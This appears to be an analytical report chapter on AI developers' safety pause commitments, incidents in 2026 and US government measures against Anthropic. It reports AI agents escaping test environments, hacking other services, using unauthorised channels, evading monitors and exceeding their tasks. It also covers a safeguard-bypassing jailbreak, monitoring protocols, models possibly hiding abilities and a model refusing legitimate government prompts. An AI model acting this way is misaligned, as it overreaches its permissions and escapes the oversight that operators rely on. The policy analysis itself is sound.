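Governments have so far created few of the powers that Winter and Bullock want, so the decision to hold back a dangerous model usually rests with the company that developed it. Some companies have promised in advance how they will decide. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky calls such promises if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a stated protective step if a model turns out to have a stated dangerous capability. In a later paper on possible triggers, Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer would delay deployment if necessary. For example, a company might promise to install filters before it releases any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon.

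The idea is attractive because people who disagree about whether AI will soon be dangerous can still agree on what to do if it is. By September 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced they would have one in time for a summit in France in 2025.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in 2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that governments adopt similar rules, which would take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones. The requirements would be strict if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows. The proposal would also require developers to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, because governments might not quickly acquire the expertise to test models reliably. Relaxing requirements when progress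 slows suits rules about future models, but slower progress would not make an existing dangerous model safer. Companies have usually promised instead to wait until their safeguards are ready.

### How Anthropic changed its pledge

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, setting out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that this system required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outran its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. A pause would start if a dangerous capability arrived before its safeguards, and would end when those safeguards were complete, whatever competitors were doing.

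The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between October 2024 and July 2026. The original policy called for stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that only prompts further tests and preparation. It said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that the abilities it first described did not need ASL-3 protection. The same revision lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it developed models at the level below. Two months later it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand.

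Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. A company that writes a trigger years in advance will sometimes choose a bad one. But *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, shows the danger of always updating the triggers. Its author imagines the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as a model that seems to deceive its developers or only pretends to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the author concludes that companies should already have paused. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a company abandoned a trigger because the trigger was mistaken or because acting on it had become expensive.

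On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entire policy that contained the threshold.

### The condition about a competitor's lead

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever others do, from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises to delay in two situations, and both depend on what it calls a "highly capable" model.

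Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, a model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. This happens if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also happens if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, provided automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

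Twice the rate means two years' progress in one. If computation and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two. AI would therefore have to achieve an 81-fold gain in one year to meet the condition, and merely doubling the usual gain to 18-fold would fall far short.

Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It will then hold back development and deployment for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It also promises to delay if every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections are worse than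 theirs.

A lead ends when a competitor catches up, even if the model has become no safer. Neither duty applies if the race is close and one competitor is careless, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If that remains true, Anthropic may never have to delay because of its lead.

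Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so its earlier pledge to pause is now optional in most circumstances.

Anthropic's main argument for the change resembles Bostrom's point about the limits of one actor's caution. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development, and the cautious developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes another reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop work. This gave the company an incentive not to admit it.

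Critics doubt that Anthropic's old policy allowed for this change. Replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post about the revision, one commenter argues that the old policy read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written from the start that it would pause only if others made equivalent commitments. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that the campaigner Nathan Calvin also objects to Anthropic dropping its promise to slow or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. These objections have force even if the new policy is wiser, because if a company withdraws a promise when keeping it might harm its interests, the public can infer little from that promise about what the company will do next time.

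The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI's requirements therefore apply unless a competitor's release gives it a reason to loosen them, whereas Anthropic must delay only after making certain findings about its competitors. Outsiders can see a release, but they cannot see what Anthropic believes about its lead. OpenAI still judges for itself whether the adjustment is safe. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI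 Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back the work or releases listed below. Each company kept sole control over when to resume.

| Measure | Trigger | Scope | Length | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August pause | Attack on Hugging Face, and signs of critical cyber ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Stronger monitoring and containment |
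| OpenAI, largest run | The same | Largest planned frontier run | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI, September pause | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after test attacks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | None announced with the decision |
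| Anthropic, summer pause | Unauthorised actions by Claude models | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Security criteria for reassigned teams |
| Anthropic, November delay | A higher internal standard, without an incident | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks, to January | Satisfactory progress on safety and security |

The summer pauses began with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI said the models were running with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and gained access to the internet.

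On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

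OpenAI used the time to tighten its monitoring. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

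In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The pause also followed reports that the company's agents had gone beyond their tasks while collecting data from US government websites, according to The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета*.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, it set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and restricted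 internet access. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Passing such a test is a stricter condition for resuming than waiting a fixed time, but OpenAI both designed the test and judged the result.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release keeps customers from using a model, but does not by itself stop the company from using it internally or training its successor.

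Anthropic's position changed over the summer. On 14 August it still insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that the training pause lasted several weeks and that the measures followed two incidents Anthropic had reported in late July, including unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately run the models involved without their normal cyber safeguards as part of a test.

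During this period Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and gave pre-training researchers security tasks. Each reassigned team had to meet "security exit criteria" before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Such criteria could be a useful release condition because they tie a team's return to finished work, but they are weaker as a public commitment if outsiders cannot inspect them.

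On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, for its next model. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January. It had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

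### Why incidents mattered more than thresholds

Only OpenAI's August measures were clearly tied to a published threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework. A Critical model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

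The incident seems to have had more influence. OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. If the two-week pause had ended when OpenAI announced it on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before that determination, though engineers may have seen earlier signs. OpenAI later described the pause as a response to the attack, made under its general commitment to slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source familiar with the companies who said that the Hugging Face incident had started a broader change in thinking about how to scale safely.

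The Critical threshold had a clearer effect on Astra's release. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached it, which required stronger safeguards both during development and before release. On 3 September, the company announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026) and said it had significantly strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The threshold therefore worked as an if-then commitment even though OpenAI released Astra, because the company had promised to have safeguards in place and needed to pause only while they were missing.

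Incidents also led to OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's summer pause. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of whether the model stayed within its instructions, and Anthropic presented its November delay as a precaution. Companies' best-known triggers mostly concerned what a model could do, but the failures of 2026 also involved how models behaved and whether companies could contain them. A developer might measure a model's hacking ability accurately and still miss a configuration error that gives the model internet access.

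An incident is hard to dispute, especially when the victim is another company, but a pause triggered by one comes after some of the harm has happened. Waiting for an incident is reasonable only if small failures come before large ones and leave time to respond. The July attack left that time, but nobody knows whether the first serious loss of control would. If that loss were irreversible, the warning would come too late, as some warnings do in the worked example.

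OpenAI's new alert procedure shows that a company can also base a trigger on conduct. It does not require proof that an attack has occurred, and it puts the burden on staff who want the activity to continue. Like the trading halt, it takes effect quickly and can end soon if the alarm is false. However, it works only if the monitor detects the activity, and it stops one activity rather than a whole training programme.

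Under Anthropic's new "speed limit", the company will not use any model that advances the frontier for research on future models during the first 14 days after training. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself and then uses its greater ability to improve itself further. The pause starts when training ends and lifts after a fixed time, so Anthropic has little to judge beyond whether the model advances the frontier. But The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* that Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. He says that even the 14-day wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that Anthropic may lengthen it.

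### A threshold that Anthropic declared met

The November delay came shortly after Anthropic stated, in an amended share prospectus on 10 November, that it had met its most important threshold, the one for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as saying it based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, Anthropic had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerned a single model and the prospectus concerned the company's expected progress.

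METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This supports the view that automation matters, but it does not establish that the rate of progress has doubled in Anthropic's sense. AI might double the speed of research compared with what people could do alone while other causes of progress weaken, leaving the overall rate unchanged. Anthropic had revised the threshold in July specifically to exclude that case.

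Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold does not stop development, but it brings the competitor clauses into consideration and can require an external review of Anthropic's published risk assessment. The company also plans other measures for this stage, including better protection against theft, detailed logs of internal AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair, Max Tegmark, responded by criticising Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

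The declaration offers some support for the argument about incentives that GovAI describes. Anthropic admitted that a threshold had been crossed once doing so no longer risked an automatic pause, even though it was about to sell shares to the public. But securities law might have produced the same admission under the old policy, because a company selling shares must tell investors about important risks. If declarations become more honest only because they have fewer consequences, the public learns more about the risks but loses protection against them.

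### Who should decide that work can resume

A company that decides whether it has met its own release condition has a financial interest in the outcome. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares in 2026, and Anthropic did so in November. Six weeks is a long delay when competitors are only a few months behind. These pressures can influence even an honest manager, because the evidence that a system is safe enough is usually open to interpretation, and every extra week of caution has an obvious financial cost.

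The pauses are some evidence against the strongest version of this objection. Both companies stopped work they wanted to do, and no regulator had forced them to. But after the summer incidents, a company that carried on as usual might have suffered a worse attack or lost customers, so pausing may also have been in its commercial interest. The decision to resume is a better test, but there is little public evidence about it. OpenAI announced its 1 October restart on 23 October, too late for anyone outside the company to influence the decision.

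Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They must report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose directors. Both bodies must approve the decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the risk anyway. At least 200 employees receive the full assessment. These rules make it harder for one executive to hide a danger, but many of the people involved may still gain if the company grows.

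Embedded evaluators are outside experts without that interest, who are meant to work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them when Amodei called for slower AI development in September, and OpenAI made the same commitment. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

A pilot review at OpenAI earlier in 2026 shows both the value and the limits of outside access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. This matters to the release condition because a pause for better monitoring should not end while models can evade the monitor. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards.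 But METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the evaluators but argues that the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators with less access can miss problems, and even those with full access may only be able to report them. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to publish comments within 30 days of receiving a risk assessment and lets them criticise the company openly, but does not give them a veto over training.

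Another weakness is that a company can declare itself satisfied without explaining why. A safety case addresses this by giving a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of this structure. Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with its developers' intentions, into eight main claims. For instance, it argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. A critic can then challenge a particular claim and ask how much of the conclusion depends on it.

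Anthropic's report lists several ways its argument might fail. Models might hide abilities better than Anthropic believes, or gain new ones suddenly as they grow. They might also recognise tests more often than expected, which would make good behaviour in tests weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which may find errors but cannot provide independent assurance about Claude. According to thezvi, METR questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

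A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release because the model does not yet exist. The developer has to predict what the model will be able to do and show that containment and monitoring would work even if it turns out to be more capable than predicted. Waiting until release to make the case is hard to defend after the attacks of 2026, in which models caused damage while their developers were still testing them. A developer could make the case before a large run, update it at set points during training, and be required to stop if the model becomes more capable than the case assumed.

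Even a good safety case leaves open who decides whether it is good enough. Thezvi worries that a less conscientious company could satisfy a reporting requirement on paper while avoiding its purpose. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training or internally deploying a frontier model. A government agency or licensed outside body would test the models, and a regulator could block training, internal use or commercial release if it found the risk unacceptable. The company would still supply much of the evidence, but the regulator could overrule its decision to continue.

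## Existing federal powers used against Anthropic in 2026

No US regulator yet has the power, proposed by Amodei, to block a frontier model whose risks are unacceptable. In 2026 the federal government twice acted against Anthropic using powers Congress had written for other purposes. In March the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of Claude. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two new models out of service for up to 19 days.

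### The export controls of June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had safeguards against misuse such as hacking. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards and was available to a smaller group. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer rather than sort customers by nationality. Its older models stayed available.

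A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had issued the directive. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Such controls can apply inside the United States because US law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export". Anthropic's statement gives the legal basis only as "national security authorities". The Commerce Department's usual authority for export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed mainly to keep militarily useful goods and technology from countries and groups that threaten the United States.

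*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company had seen the method find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

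There is a reasonable case for what the department did. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, yet it expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. An official who saw a narrow jailbreak three days after the release could not be sure that a broader one wouldn't soon follow. If the department could lift the controls within weeks, a false alarm would do far less harm than a wave of attacks on foreign or American computers. Anthropic replied that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

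By 1 July the department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the department had never explained the controls. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic fixed something, officials decided the danger was small, or the two sides made a deal.

The power was also poorly suited to the danger. The directive covered foreigners, including engineers at Anthropic who might have helped to fix the problem, but not American criminals, who could exploit a jailbreak as easily as foreign ones. It worked something like a safety recall only because Anthropic chose to disable the models for everyone.

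### The dispute over military use

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

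On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Hegseth threatened at that meeting to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

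Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence.

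The formal determination followed on 3 March. Hegseth relied on two laws that allow the department to exclude a risky supplier, one from 2010 (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and one from 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713). The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic challenged the designations on 9 March in two courts, because the 2018 law has its own route for appeals.

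### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth threatened to use a much stronger part of the Defense Production Act than the one behind the Biden administration's reporting rule. This part lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other work. Congress passed the act during the Korean War, when the government usually needed more steel or equipment from factories that already made them.

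It is unclear how far this power extends to an AI developer. The two restrictions on Claude were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce, so the department could have demanded the same model on different terms. Demanding that Anthropic retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would go further, because the company would have to make a product it did not sell. No court ruled on either kind of demand, because the department never issued an order. Lawfare reported that by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the designation.

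The threat could still influence the negotiations. Anthropic could have contested the legal basis for a formal order, but a threat made in a meeting requires no finding and leaves a judge little to review. Any power broad enough to compel a developer in an emergency can also be used as a threat when there is no emergency.

### The government's case

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". If each supplier could add its own limits to those in the law, commanders would have to check a company's terms before using a tool they depended on. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the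 use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection.

Michael's memorandum of 2 March, the government's main written justification, argued that the danger went beyond the contract. Neither Anthropic nor the department can fully explain how a model produces its answers. A developer that disapproved of a war could train a new version to fail at certain tasks, and the department might discover this only during an operation. Versions of Claude had refused legitimate government work before. In 2025 a commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

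Writing for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the government's position, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses after its product has become essential. In its analysis, Lawfare questioned the designation but agreed that Claude raised some real concerns about the supplier's reliability.

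### Two courts and two definitions

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the 2010 law. She ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The 2010 law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. Lin held that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms isn't an adversary. Anthropic had also shown that it could not view, alter or shut down Claude once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version first. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to stop military contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

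Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before acting. Michael's memorandum listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for its higher risk level.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in the challenge under the 2018 law. That law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation and required no bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as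 quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech and due-process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness.

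The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because they concern different definitions and Lin also reviewed the president's government-wide ban. The majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. But its reading of the 2018 law could affect every AI developer, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. An official could treat even a model's refusal to assist a coup or obey an illegal order as manipulation of the product, but would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security.

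The designation under the 2018 law remains in force and bars Claude from Defense Department work, including work by the department's contractors, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that Lin's permanent injunction against the other designation still stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

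### The five parts

| Part | Export controls | Designation, 2010 law | Designation, 2018 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reported jailbreak; no published standard | Risk of sabotage by an adversary | Risk of manipulation by any person |
| Action | No access for foreign nationals | Exclusion from national-security systems | Removal from the department's systems and contractors' defence work |
| Holder | Commerce Department | Defense Secretary | Defense Secretary |
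| Release condition | None published | None; the company could ask for reconsideration | None; the company could ask for reconsideration |
| Check | No written reasons; limited court review | Notice to Congress; federal trial court | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Lifted by 1 July | Struck down in August | Upheld in September |

Congress published the criteria for the designations long before the dispute, so judges could compare them with the facts. Nobody outside the government knows what standard Fable 5 failed to meet, so other developers cannot tell which jailbreaks would lead to the same order.

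None of the measures had a stated release condition, and it is unclear whether Anthropic could have ended the designations even by accepting "all lawful uses". On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. But the government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation, which would mean that Anthropic could do nothing to have it lifted.

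How soon the courts gave Anthropic relief depended on whether they would suspend the measure before a final ruling. Lin did so 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the administration then removed the labels she had blocked, according to WTOP's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026). By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference by judges during an active military conflict. Its final decision came 200 days after Anthropic filed, when the 180-day period for removing Claude had ended.

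The June controls ended within 19 days, so even a judge who ruled as quickly as Lin would have done little about them. Anthropic would also have had to rely largely on constitutional claims, because Congress has exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general law that companies use to challenge federal agencies.

As a further check, the 2010 law requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures. Lin treated this as a breach of the law, but the requirement had not delayed the designation.

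### Telling haste from punishment

The June export controls seem to have been imposed hastily but for roughly their proper purpose, since preventing foreigners from misusing a powerful hacking tool is close to what export controls are for. The department also lifted them quickly. Lin found that the actions of February and March were punishment, and Anthropic might suspect the same motive in June because the same administration had designated it a supply-chain risk three months earlier. The secrecy does not settle the question, because officials might give no reasons whether they were acting in haste or out of a grudge.

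A better test is how the government treated other developers. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws that the jailbroken Fable found. If Commerce had confirmed this and taken no action against OpenAI, haste would be a poor explanation. Test results dated before the directive would support Commerce, and so would a record showing that it lifted the controls because Anthropic had repaired the weakness. None of this evidence is public.

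There is much more evidence about the Defense Department. Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties before Michael had written his justification, which counts against the department. So does their scope, because a fear that Claude might fail in battle cannot explain a ban on its use by the housing-finance regulator, or an order to private companies about their unrelated business. In April, senior White House officials were also talking with Anthropic about working together on its Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

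Lin saw the same inconsistency in the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential rather than dangerous. The government can partly answer this, since a supplier can be both valuable and unreliable. But an order compelling Anthropic to drop its two limits would have resolved only the complaint about the contract, not the fear of sabotage, because forcing a company to supply a model does little to make the company more trustworthy.

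Some evidence supports the government. Hegseth's January rule applied to every AI supplier, so the department had a reason to reject Anthropic's terms that was unrelated to Amodei's public statements. But officials can have a legitimate concern and still want to punish a critic, so the legal test for retaliation is whether the government would have taken the same action if the company had kept quiet. The January rule makes it likely that the department would have ended the contract anyway, but it does not explain the wider ban.

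### Whether a missing power leads to worse ones

Winter and Bullock argue that an unprepared government will regulate harshly or incompetently, and the June controls are good evidence for this. Officials had no ordinary procedure for withdrawing Fable if they believed it was unsafe, so they used a power based on the user's nationality. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could have required a written finding and an independent test of the jailbreak, and specified what repair would end the suspension.

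The argument explains the Pentagon dispute much less well, because the department already had a suitable power. It could stop buying Claude under ordinary procurement rules, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government argued that these rules did not adequately cover Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Lin noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this concern and that existing rules appeared to address it. Officials still chose the harsher measure, so an additional power over AI models might only have given them another way to pressure the company.

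A purpose-built power can still make misuse easier to prove if Congress defines it narrowly. Anthropic defeated one designation partly because the law said "adversary", while the government kept the other partly because that law said "any person", although the company's conduct was the same. Congress would also have to decide what happens to the older powers. If a new law requires evidence and a quick appeal but leaves export controls available for the same purpose, officials can avoid those requirements by going back to export controls. Making the new law the only way to withdraw an unsafe model would prevent this, but the government could not then act against a danger the drafters had not foreseen.

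## Emergency shutdown powers proposed in Congress and California

Two American proposals from 2026 would give officials a power designed for stopping a dangerous AI model, instead of relying on export or procurement law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. In November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released a report proposing that the state legislature create a similar power. The federal bill would let officials act only after an incident, while the California proposal would let them act on evidence that a catastrophe was imminent.

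### Whom the federal bill covers

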